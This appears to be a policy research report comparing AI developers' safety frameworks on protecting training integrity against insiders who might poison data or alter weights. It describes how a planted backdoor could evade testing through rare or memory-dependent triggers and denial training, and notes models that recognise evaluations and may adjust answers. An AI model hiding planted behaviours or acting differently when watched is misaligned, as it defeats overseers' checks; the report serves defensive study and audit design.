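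Running more random tests raises the chance of finding a planted trigger only slowly. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests, a tester who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including it. In one check on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta used an automated classifier to search 188,011 test transcripts for emotional language. That many random requests would still have only about a 17% chance of including the trigger, and someone would then have to recognize one strange answer as a sign of tampering. If the insider chose a long string of random characters as the trigger, no realistic number of random tests would find it.

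A trigger could also depend on information that test accounts lack. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced models that carry context about a user from one conversation to another. An insider could in principle make a behavior depend on that history, such as the user mentioning a job in government purchasing weeks earlier. Testers who start every conversation afresh would never trigger the behavior.

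The behaviors planted in these experiments were simple: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, or complying with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. An insider could avoid some of that weakening by adding the backdoor examples late in training, so this result is only modestly reassuring.

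Some planted behaviors don't need a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen words as negative. An insider could use the same method against a competitor's name. Testers could find this bias more easily than a secret phrase because it would appear whenever the name did, but they would still need a reason to ask about that company.

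### Tests that training teams do not see

Two of Meta's provisions come closer than anything else in the four frameworks to a check for planted behavior. Under the first, Meta withholds certain tests from the teams that train its models. These tests cover refusals, propensities such as deception, and abilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

An insider without access to Meta's refusal tests would find it harder to adjust an alteration until the model passes them. Suppose an engineer wants a model to help one group with cyberattacks and trains it on examples of doing so. The examples might also make the model more willing to help everyone else. Without the tests, the engineer has to guess how many corrective examples the model needs to pass.

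A careful tamperer could guess quite well what later tests would check. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful question that the model was supposed to refuse. This kept refusals normal when the trigger was absent, and it did not require knowing which tests anyone would run later.

Another advantage of private tests is that models recognize them less often. Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion of being evaluated in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. If an insider trained a model to hide a behavior whenever a prompt looked like a test, the internal tests would be more likely to expose it.

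Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark showed awareness of being tested at the highest rate the group had yet observed. Meta's follow-up found evidence that this awareness affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Meta also concedes that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make an entire evaluation look credible, and that it cannot rule this out by studying behavior alone.

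Meta tested checkpoints of Muse Spark at regular intervals during training, as well as the versions it considered for launch. If a model suddenly became more deceptive between two checkpoints, investigators would know which period of training to examine, provided the behavior appeared in the tests.

Meta's rule on withheld tests covers only "specific" evaluations and restricts only the teams conducting training, not the people who write and run the tests. Meta does not state whether executives who oversee both groups may see the tests.

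### Meta's model spec

In the second provision, Meta promises to publish a model spec, a document describing how each of its frontier models should behave. Meta says the spec will cover honesty, following instructions, accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, among other things. Meta will then test how well its models adhere to the spec and include the results in its preparedness reports. The framework sets no deadline for publishing the spec.

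No published version of the spec has been found. In April, Meta referred to an "internal behavior specification". In July, it reported how well Muse Spark 1.1 followed its principles, so some of the promised results seem to have come out before the document.

In the July tests, an auditor, apparently another AI model, tried to lead Muse Spark 1.1 into breaking a requirement, and a judge decided whether it had. Meta sorted the scenarios by type:

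| Type of scenario | Number of scenarios | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Principles conflict, but one answer is clearly right | 237 | 8.86% |
| The limits of a single requirement | 299 | 0.67% |
| Principles conflict, and no single answer is required | 797 | 0.63% |
| Genuinely ambiguous | 18 | 5.56% |

Tests like these could catch an insider who made a model generally dishonest or resistant to shutdown, but they are weaker at detecting favoritism. When several contractors could do a job well, the model isn't required to recommend a particular one, and in such cases Meta's judge counted only blatant violations. A model could recommend the same acceptable contractor every time without any single answer being blatantly wrong. Testers would have to compare many answers, perhaps swapping the companies' names to see whether the recommendation depended on the name or the facts.

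Most of the failures in the first group followed a pattern that could also hide a backdoor. The model typically found the right answer, defended it repeatedly, and then gave in late in the conversation, most often after accepting a false claim of authorization. A secret password planted by an insider would have a similar effect, so a tester who found it by chance might mistake it for the weakness Meta already knew about.

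Meta also tried 98 unfamiliar scenarios, such as new forms of government and conversations with nonhuman participants. The model reasoned soundly in all but two. This is useful evidence that its good behavior extends beyond familiar situations, but 98 scenarios cover very few of the specific conditions that could trigger planted behavior.

Meta separately had another model conduct 84 interviews with Muse Spark 1.1 about its nature and values. Muse Spark named honesty as the most important value and also mentioned loyalty to the user. Meta does not treat these answers as facts about the model. They would be poor evidence against tampering, because an insider who planted a loyalty to someone else could also train the model to deny it.

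Publishing the spec would still be worthwhile. Customers have far more conversations with a model than its testers do. If some customers noticed a consistent bias, they could compare it with the spec, and Meta would find it harder to dismiss the bias as a matter of style.

### Searching for a hidden behavior

Researchers have begun to develop methods that look for planted behavior directly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that requires no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tries pieces of that text as possible triggers and checks whether any cause unusual patterns in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the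 next one.

The researchers recovered working triggers from a range of models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a model cannot use it. It works best when a trigger always produces much the same output, so a loyalty that the model expresses differently in every conversation would be harder to find.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether people could find a hidden objective planted in a model. The researchers trained the model to give answers that it believed the scoring system used in training would rate highly, even when they were worse for the user. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which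 could only converse with the model, did not.

With only four teams, the study cannot establish how much the extra access contributed. The hidden objective also influenced many ordinary answers, and the training data included documents about the scoring system's flaws. Both gave investigators evidence to find, and an insider would try to leave less of it.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a broader test. It consists of 56 models with planted behaviors of 14 kinds, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and the researchers trained the models not to disclose these behaviors when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with various tools. It did best with tools that generated many different prompts, which require no access to the weights, although tools for examining a model's internal workings sometimes helped. Models that had learned their behavior from example conversations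 were harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents, which suggests that behavior planted through doctored fine-tuning examples may be harder to detect.

Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft can give investigators the weights and training data of any model they build themselves. None of them promises in its framework to have those searched for planted behavior. Microsoft announced its backdoor scanner in February 2026, the same month it issued the current edition of its framework, but the framework does not mention scanning for backdoors.

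## Security provisions at Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA

Of these five developers, Cohere comes closest to protecting training integrity. It names data poisoning as a risk to its own training and tracks where its data comes from, a control that Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft do not describe in their frameworks. Magic, G42 and NVIDIA mainly restrict access to model weights, and Naver's framework does not address security.

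Most of these texts are older than the large developers' current ones. Cohere (2025) announced version 1.0 of its framework on February 11, 2025, and no later version has been found. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported the launch of G42's framework on February 6 of that year. Magic, a coding-model startup, had an *AGI Readiness Policy* by March 2025, when METR listed it. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), applies from August 2025. It probably replaced an earlier edition, since METR already listed an NVIDIA framework that March. Only Naver is known to have issued a new version in 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) took effect on July 7, 2026, replacing its first framework, which dates from June 17, 2024.

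California's SB 53 may partly explain why the others have changed so little. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law requires a framework only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Cohere and Magic probably fall below at least one of these limits. NVIDIA easily exceeds the revenue limit, but Simkin and colleagues write that it has no frontier models under development. They define a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. California's definition depends on computing power, so an NVIDIA model that only matched the best existing models could meet California's definition but not NVIDIA's.

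### Training data at Cohere and NVIDIA

Cohere's framework (2025) divides a model's life into stages and lists the risks and safeguards for each. It lists data poisoning first among the risks for both data preparation and training. For data preparation, Cohere says it applies "detailed data lineage controls", which include "tracking the source, pre-processing steps, storage location, and access permissions". It also has controls on outside suppliers, such as data vendors and annotators, and uses just-in-time access, which lets employees use a resource only when they need it.

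These measures apply to Cohere's own training, not to customers' deployments. If an engineer added 300 examples that favored one contractor, a good lineage record would show that no customer, vendor or approved program had supplied them. But Cohere does not say that anyone checks the record before training begins, or that a second person must approve new data. An engineer who can enter a false source could still get the examples into the training data.

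It is also unclear whether Cohere had its own employees in mind. It identifies threats partly from public catalogs of attacks on AI systems, and its warning that undetected poisoning could let "malicious actors" exploit a model, for example to expose sensitive information, seems to describe an outside attacker. In a separate passage on company-wide security, Cohere says its access controls protect against "insider and external threats" and that it restricts internal access to unreleased weights even further. The two passages cover an employee who doctors data only if they are read together.

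Cohere also uses the word "modification". It writes that managing AI risks in an enterprise environment involves protecting models and the systems around them from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", almost the same words US federal law uses to define information security. The sentence is broad enough to include tampering, but it describes an area of work, mostly from the customer's point of view, and does not commit Cohere to any particular control.

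Outside its framework, Cohere signs the finished models it hosts on Hugging Face, according to Plushcap's *Securing AI supply chains*, a summary of a post Cohere published on October 30, 2025. Customers can use the signature to check that nobody has changed a model since Cohere signed it. The summary lists backdoors and hidden biases among the dangers that signing reduces, but signing helps only against those introduced after Cohere signs the model.

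Simkin and colleagues come closest to discussing training integrity when they describe NeMo Curator, an NVIDIA tool for preparing training data. It is meant to admit only vetted data, which "minimizes the risk of bias or malicious content being embedded in the model". It also keeps "provenance records of dataset sources, transformations, and filtering criteria". They present the tool as helping developers in general, though NVIDIA may well use it on its own data.

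NVIDIA's reported measures for its own training data are mostly quality control. The company removes near-duplicates, prunes noisy material and excludes content that could make misuse more likely, such as known images of child sexual abuse. A polite, accurate example that recommends one contractor would pass all of these filters.

### Access to weights and training systems

Magic's policy covers more assets than most. In the passages that METR quotes, Magic promises "internal compartmentalization" to "limit unauthorized access to LLM training environments, code, and parameters". This promise applies to Magic's own training and covers the places where someone would tamper with it. Among the large developers, only Amazon has a comparably broad rule, which applies to anyone who works on "any model systems or data".

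Magic's stated aim is still to make its weights extremely hard to steal, at first for non-state actors and eventually for states. It reasons that refusals and misuse monitoring work only while it securely holds the model. Compartmentalization would keep engineers out of other teams' training environments but not their own.

Magic also promises these measures only once it sees evidence that its models are proficient at cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication or possibly helping with biological weapons. Like Microsoft and Amazon, Magic could introduce the stricter controls after someone has already tampered with the training data.

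Simkin and colleagues address the security of NVIDIA's weights in a single sentence, which says that when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and ensure "rigorous security protocols". They do not say who is essential, what the protocols are, or how long "initially" lasts. They also plan to restrict "at-will fine tuning" of frontier models in NVIDIA's NeMo Customizer. This would stop customers from training away a model's refusals, but it does not restrict NVIDIA's own engineers.

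NVIDIA releases many models openly, and for those an alteration before release is a greater danger than theft.

G42 has the most elaborate scheme for protecting weights, with four security levels that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The goals below come from the framework as METR quotes it, and the measures come from the summary on G42's website.

| Level | Goal | Measures |
|---|---|---|
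| 1 | No special protection, because the model has minimal hazardous capabilities | None; the model may be suitable for open release |
| 2 | Make it highly unlikely that a malicious person or organization, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights or sensitive data | Access controls, red-teaming and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets | Encryption, multi-party access controls and zero-trust architecture |
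| 4 | Resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights | "Maximum security measures" |

The top two levels have almost the same goal. Level 3 is broader because it also covers algorithmic secrets, so it is unclear what a model would gain at level 4.

The phrase in G42's summary closest to training integrity is "multi-party access controls", at level 3. These controls require more than one person to take part before anyone gets access. If G42 applied them to changing weights as well as reading them, no engineer could edit a checkpoint alone. None of the four large developers explicitly promises this for its weights. But G42 presents the levels as protection against theft, data breaches and unauthorized access to its models, and the summary does not mention insiders or training data. A widely used model with no dangerous abilities would stay at level 1, where G42 requires no additional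 security.

### Frameworks without capability thresholds

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, all except those of Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver use capability thresholds. These three companies pay more attention to how people use a model, which should work better against tampering than a capability trigger does.

Cohere sells mainly to businesses and argues that the same model poses different risks in different settings. It rates the likelihood of malware generation as low in a company that controls how its staff use AI, and says a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. It also criticizes the research behind capability thresholds, saying that studies of biological risk do not account for the steps an attacker needs beyond getting information and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks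 that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere's basic controls have the advantage of applying whether or not a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They would cover a mid-sized coding model that an insider had trained to write insecure code, even though such a model would fall below Microsoft's and Amazon's thresholds. Cohere rates insecure code as a medium-to-high risk in both likelihood and severity, but treats it as unintentional.

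A focus on observable risks gives little attention to secret loyalties, because nobody has publicly found one in a deployed frontier model. Cohere could take data poisoning seriously, because researchers have demonstrated it many times, and still never look for poisoning that instills a secret loyalty, the kind that would matter most to someone seeking power.

Cohere considers a model ready for release if it shows no "significant regressions" compared with earlier models. This is stricter in one respect than Meta's fixed limits, under which an insider could undo most of a safety improvement and still pass. Under Cohere's rule, the company would have to investigate and fix a large drop on a measured behavior. The rule cannot catch a behavior that no test measures, or one already present in the previous model.

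Cohere's chief scientist decides whether to release the model. The modeling organization runs the final evaluation itself, so an insider there might know the tests in advance. Meta, by contrast, withholds some tests from its training teams.

Cohere could also find it harder to detect and remove an alteration after release. Some customers run its models on their own computers, where Cohere has no access to their data or systems. It would not see a suspicious pattern of answers there unless a customer reported it, and it could not restore an earlier version by itself. But customers can run their own tests before using a model, and Cohere offers to help.

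NVIDIA scores products from 1 to 5 on their intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores determines the level of oversight. For intended use, a retail product scores 1 and a defense product scores 4. At level 4 a business unit leader must approve the risk assessment, and at level 5, which includes all frontier models, an independent committee must approve it. The committee is a better safeguard against a senior insider, because the head of a business unit may be the person who wants the model altered.

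Within each assessment, Simkin and colleagues score individual hazards with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The result lies between 1 and 64. If a team considers it very unlikely that an insider will plant a backdoor and gives it a frequency of 1, the score can be at most 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. In a sample analysis, Simkin and colleagues give disinformation produced by adversarial prompts a score of 49.

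The formula gives hidden faults the highest detectability rating, which suits a backdoor. But its severity measure covers only how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, not how much damage it does. A team that ranked hazards by score would probably work on common prompt attacks long before rare but disastrous tampering.

Naver has moved furthest from judging models by their capabilities. In its first framework, Naver (2024) planned to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Its second framework covers services that may combine several models, a shift that Edaily also reported. Naver now sets the level of scrutiny for a service based on its possible impact, whether South Korean law defines its field as high-risk, and whether its scope of use is broad or narrow.

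In Naver's framework, broad use triggers safety measures suited to the service but no limits on who may change a model, though it would be a good trigger for protection against tampering. The closest the current text comes to training integrity is a promise to evaluate "whether the AI service operates as intended". This evaluation applies to Naver's own services and could expose an alteration only if the altered behavior appeared during it.

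In its 2024 text, Naver mentioned the danger of people "deliberately manipulating these systems to catastrophic effect", by which it meant misuse, such as using an AI system to develop biochemical weapons, rather than tampering with the system itself. In its 2026 text, Naver says its services increasingly combine its own models with external ones. An insider at a supplier could alter an external model, and Naver does not mention checking where these models come from or whether anyone has changed them.

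### Comparison with the large developers

The table uses the same questions for all five developers. The entries for Magic cover the security clauses that METR quotes, and those for G42 cover METR's excerpts and G42's own summaries.

| Developer | Asset and harm | Adversary | Most useful control against tampering | Proof offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Theft of weights; unauthorized access to training environments and code | Non-state actors, later states | Compartmentalized access, once models show dangerous abilities | None in the security clauses |
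| Naver | No security provisions | None named | General safety evaluations of services | Progress reports and advice from outside experts, neither specific to security |
| G42 | Theft of weights and secrets; data breaches | Criminals, terrorists and state-backed groups | Multi-party access controls at level 3 | Internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report |
| Cohere | Poisoning of data; theft or modification of models | Insiders and outsiders | Data lineage and just-in-time access | Alignment with SOC 2 Type II; outside penetration tests |
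| NVIDIA | Access to weights | None named | Limiting weights to essential personnel | Model cards, which do not specifically cover security |

Even the companies that offer evidence of their security offer little about training integrity. G42 promises annual external reviews of its compliance, but its security levels mostly address theft, so a clean review would be little evidence against tampering. Cohere says it aligns its security program with SOC 2 Type II, which is a weaker claim than saying an auditor has examined its training systems. Its penetration tests cover ways to break into models and the software packages that contain them, not unapproved changes to training data.

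Cohere goes further than any of the four large developers on training data, because it names poisoning as a threat and describes a control over the data's origin. But Amazon's two-person rule for code is more specific than Cohere's mention of "code reviews", and Meta more clearly promises to protect weights from tampering by insiders. A framework that applied both Cohere's lineage records and Amazon's two-person rule to training data would come close to the change control that all nine companies leave out.

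Cohere had published its text by February 2025. Amazon's current framework dates from the same month, and those of the other large developers came later. Meta, Microsoft and xAI could therefore have adopted similar language when they revised their frameworks. Cohere is also much smaller than those companies, which makes it harder to argue that recording the origin of training data is too burdensome to promise.

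### Signatories without a framework

Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had no comparable framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, listed six that had not published one:

- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu AI

METR notes that, of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. The index does not cover anything these companies may have published in 2026.

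Several of the six, including Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, release model weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can search those weights for backdoors, which they cannot do with a closed model. But without the training data and a record of changes to it, they would have little chance of finding out who planted one.

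## Outside evidence that the stated controls exist

Outsiders can learn from a framework what a company promises or says it already does, but to verify this they need results they can check or the findings of an outside examiner. Very little such evidence about tampering is public for Meta, xAI, Amazon or Microsoft. Meta has disclosed the most about altered weights and Microsoft the most about insiders, but in both cases readers depend on the company's own account.

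### Meta's preparedness reports

Meta promises in its framework to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model release, whether closed or open. Each report is to include an overview of Meta's weight security and its practices against internal threats. In an April 8, 2026 post, Meta added that it would use these reports to explain where its evaluations had fallen short.

The report on Muse Spark followed on April 28. It is more than 150 pages long, with less than one page on security. Meta describes a strategy against "tampering and theft" and says it limits access to weights with preventive controls on both reading and writing. The mention of writing is useful because Meta's framework does not distinguish read access from write access.

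Meta also keeps a central inventory of its weights and looks for unregistered copies, which could help expose a checkpoint that an engineer had swapped in. It gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls to higher scores. The score depends on "a range of factors" that Meta does not list. If those factors include how many people use a model, the scores would be a better basis for protecting against tampering than the framework's capability tiers. A central team watches continuously for signs of unauthorized access, tampering or theft.

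This is more than Meta discloses in its framework, and it describes current practice rather than a plan. But Meta does not say how many people may write to the weights, whether one person can do so alone, or whether anyone has tested the monitoring with a simulated change. By contrast, it publishes refusal rates for dangerous requests to a tenth of a percentage point. The security section also lists no shortcomings, and every control in it concerns the weights, so it is unclear whether any would stop an employee from tampering with training data.

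It is debatable whether Meta has delivered the promised overview of its practices against internal threats, since the section does not mention employees or insiders. Meta could reply that access controls and monitoring apply to staff as much as to hackers, and that it promised only an overview. But the section does not explain how Meta handles the risk from staff whose job includes changing the model.

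Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 covers security in two sentences and refers readers to the April description. By then Meta had decided to offer the new model to outside developers, so an alteration could have reached their products as well as Meta's own app.

The reports have two other limits as evidence. Meta warns that its April results for the app hold only for the period around the launch, because it may update the system behind the app frequently. Meta also does not publish reports on models it uses only internally. For those, it promises to give the authorities a summary of its risk assessments "as appropriate".

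### Amazon's and Microsoft's answers to the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies write their own answers. One question is whether they have a program to detect insider threats, and another is how they control access to model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, which are most of the things a tamperer might alter.

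In its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), Microsoft answers yes to the question about insiders. It says that it has a dedicated insider threat team and that its red teams always assume the attacker has insider access. It also says that it monitors its AI environments for internal threats and uses just-in-time access. Microsoft's frontier framework does not mention the insider threat team, so a control's omission from a framework is weak evidence that the company lacks it.

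The answer is weaker on what an insider might do. Microsoft says it encrypts "model weights, and other relevant elements" to reduce the risk of theft, without saying whether those elements include training data. Its software for managing security settings tracks changes, but Microsoft does not connect this tracking with training. In its answer on data quality, Microsoft says teams may have to assess whether a dataset is suitable and inclusive, but not whether they must check who has edited it.

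In early 2025, an independent body certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the management of those two products, so it provides little evidence about who can alter a model during training. Microsoft's SOC 2 reports also provide little evidence about this unless their scope includes the training systems.

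In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), completed in November, Amazon answers the questions on security and insiders by referring readers to its February Frontier Model Safety Framework. The framework describes specific controls, including the two-person rule for code, but these answers add no evidence that Amazon follows it.

Amazon gives more detail on how it shapes the behavior of its Nova models. It names two main "control levers", the training data and the filters on prompts and responses. An insider who wanted to change a Nova model's behavior would look for the same two. Amazon explains how it uses them during development but not who may change them or who has to approve a change.

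Amazon brought in two outside evaluators for its Nova Premier model. Nemesys Insights assessed whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and METR assessed whether it could automate AI research. These evaluations are better evidence than anything Amazon offers about its staff controls, but they concern the model's abilities rather than any hidden preferences. Amazon also publishes service cards, its version of model cards, that outline how it tests the Nova models.

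### xAI's model cards and its security claim

In August 2025, xAI promised in its model cards to publish its system prompts, but it no longer appears to keep that promise. Of the statements in the cards, this one bears most directly on who can alter Grok. The cards are otherwise mainly useful for checking promises about the model's behavior.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a model card that listed a rate of 71.9%. In the card, xAI argued that the model was less capable of dangerous tasks than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Both points may be true, but the framework included no exception for either.

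Readers could detect this breach because xAI had published both a limit and a result. In the same framework, xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information, but it published no limit or result for that claim. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the ailabwatch blog, did not find it credible. He cited the engineer who allegedly downloaded the code repository, and news on the day of the claim that xAI had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public. He also noted that even Google does not claim to be that secure.

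The leaked conversations are weak evidence, since a company that is careless with chats can still protect its model weights. The alleged download of the code is more relevant. Stein-Perlman's best point is that xAI gave no reasons for its claim. He suggested that xAI could let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly, publish redacted results of penetration tests, or at least outline why it believed the claim.

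xAI is not known to have replied publicly, and it dropped the claim from its June 2026 framework. The dispute was only about theft, so even a convincing reply would not have shown whether an employee could alter Grok.

Model cards can also change without notice. According to Stein-Perlman, the Grok 4 card at first named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of the model's hacking abilities. A day or two later the name was gone, although the card still cited third-party testing and carried the same date. The reason is unknown. Without the name, readers cannot ask the tester whether xAI described the results fairly.

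### Independent ratings

None of the main outside assessments appears to score tampering separately from theft. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies, including Meta and xAI but not Amazon or Microsoft. They used 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Area | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
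| Risk assessment | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |
| Overall, on a scale up to 4.3 | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

No indicator is named for tampering, insiders or weight security, though a few are relevant, such as those on whistleblowing and system prompt transparency. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Meta answered and xAI did not. It recommends that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so xAI's grades do not reflect the framework xAI issued on June 30.

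For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute assessed how companies reduce risk against the European Union's code of practice, which explicitly covers insider threats. But the evidence sheet's entries for Meta and xAI list safeguards against misuse, such as filters and safety training, and do not mention insiders.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks, including those of all four developers, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and Meta received 21%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

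Stelling and colleagues treat security as "containment", which they define as preventing theft or self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out). That definition does not obviously cover an insider who alters a model. Cohere, which comes closest of the nine developers to protecting its training data, received the lowest score of all. The study can still be right, because Cohere's framework omits much else that the criteria cover, but its scores are poor evidence of whether a company protects training integrity.

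Stelling and colleagues also caution that their scores measure whether the documents contain commitments and may not reflect what companies do. A company could raise its score by writing a better framework without changing its controls.

METR's December 2025 comparison lists which elements each framework contains and quotes the relevant passages, but doesn't score them. METR names insiders as one source of risk to weights, but describes the purpose of weight security as keeping unauthorized people from getting the weights. By this method, promises to prevent "tampering" and "unauthorized transfer" would both count as weight security.

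### What companies can safely disclose

Companies have a fair reason not to publish everything about their security. Someone who knows what size of transfer sets off an alarm can stay below it, and knowing which edits an automated check examines lets them make a different kind. Meta gives this reason for withholding details of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In its framework, Meta says it may redact trade secrets from preparedness reports and promises to explain its reasons where it can do so safely.

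Critics can answer that nobody can check a general statement, such as Meta's promise of "heightened access controls". California's SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because a company that promises two approvals for every change to training data is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promises appropriate controls. Under the law, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

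The argument for secrecy is also weaker for tampering than for theft. An outside thief may know nothing about a company's defenses, but an engineer on the data team already knows whether a colleague has to approve a new dataset, and would learn nothing new from a published rule. Companies could disclose which changes need a second person's approval, as Amazon already has for code, while keeping alarm settings and the names of approvers secret.

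A confidential audit could settle more, because the auditor would see the details and publish only the scope of the audit, the tests and the conclusion. To check change control, an auditor could start from the files that a training run read and trace each one back to the person who approved it. Starting from the company's list of approved changes would miss any that were never recorded. The auditor could also have an employee submit harmless, marked examples without approval and check whether they reached a test run.

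Such an audit would test whether people generally follow the rule. Suppose 5% of changes to training data skipped approval. A random sample of 60 changes would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if an insider made a single unapproved change among 10,000, the same sample would have only a 0.6% chance of including it. A clean audit would therefore be good evidence that a company has a working control, but weak evidence that nobody has evaded it.

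Confidentiality means that outsiders have to trust an auditor whom the company has probably chosen and paid. They can judge the work only if they know what the auditor examined. "The auditor found no problems with model security" would be nearly useless, while "the auditor traced 60 changes to the training data of the current model" would be informative. Auditors would also need a standard. NIST's 2024 guidance on training data could be a starting point, though it does not clearly require a second person.

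### The White House timetable for auditors

Some outside audits may begin soon. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. On December 3 they agreed on the first deadlines with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX owns xAI, so the accord presumably covers Grok. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it.

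Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. A roadmap of technical safety controls is due the same day. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by the end of January 2027, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

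The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. None of the deadlines reported so far is for publishing the auditors' findings.

It is unclear whether the audits will cover training integrity. CFi.CN gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what the roadmap will cover. Cybersecurity could include protection against an insider who alters a model, but companies have usually taken it to mean keeping attackers out and preventing weights from leaking. If "monitoring the safety of models" means testing finished models, the auditors could easily miss a planted behavior with a rare trigger, just as the companies' own testers could.

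The January standards are more promising. In financial auditing, "internal controls" include rules that prevent the same employee from both approving and recording a transaction. If the signatories apply this idea to training, they would need a second person to approve changes to data and code. Meta and xAI would then have to adopt a control that neither has promised in its framework, while Amazon and Microsoft could still choose whether to adopt it.
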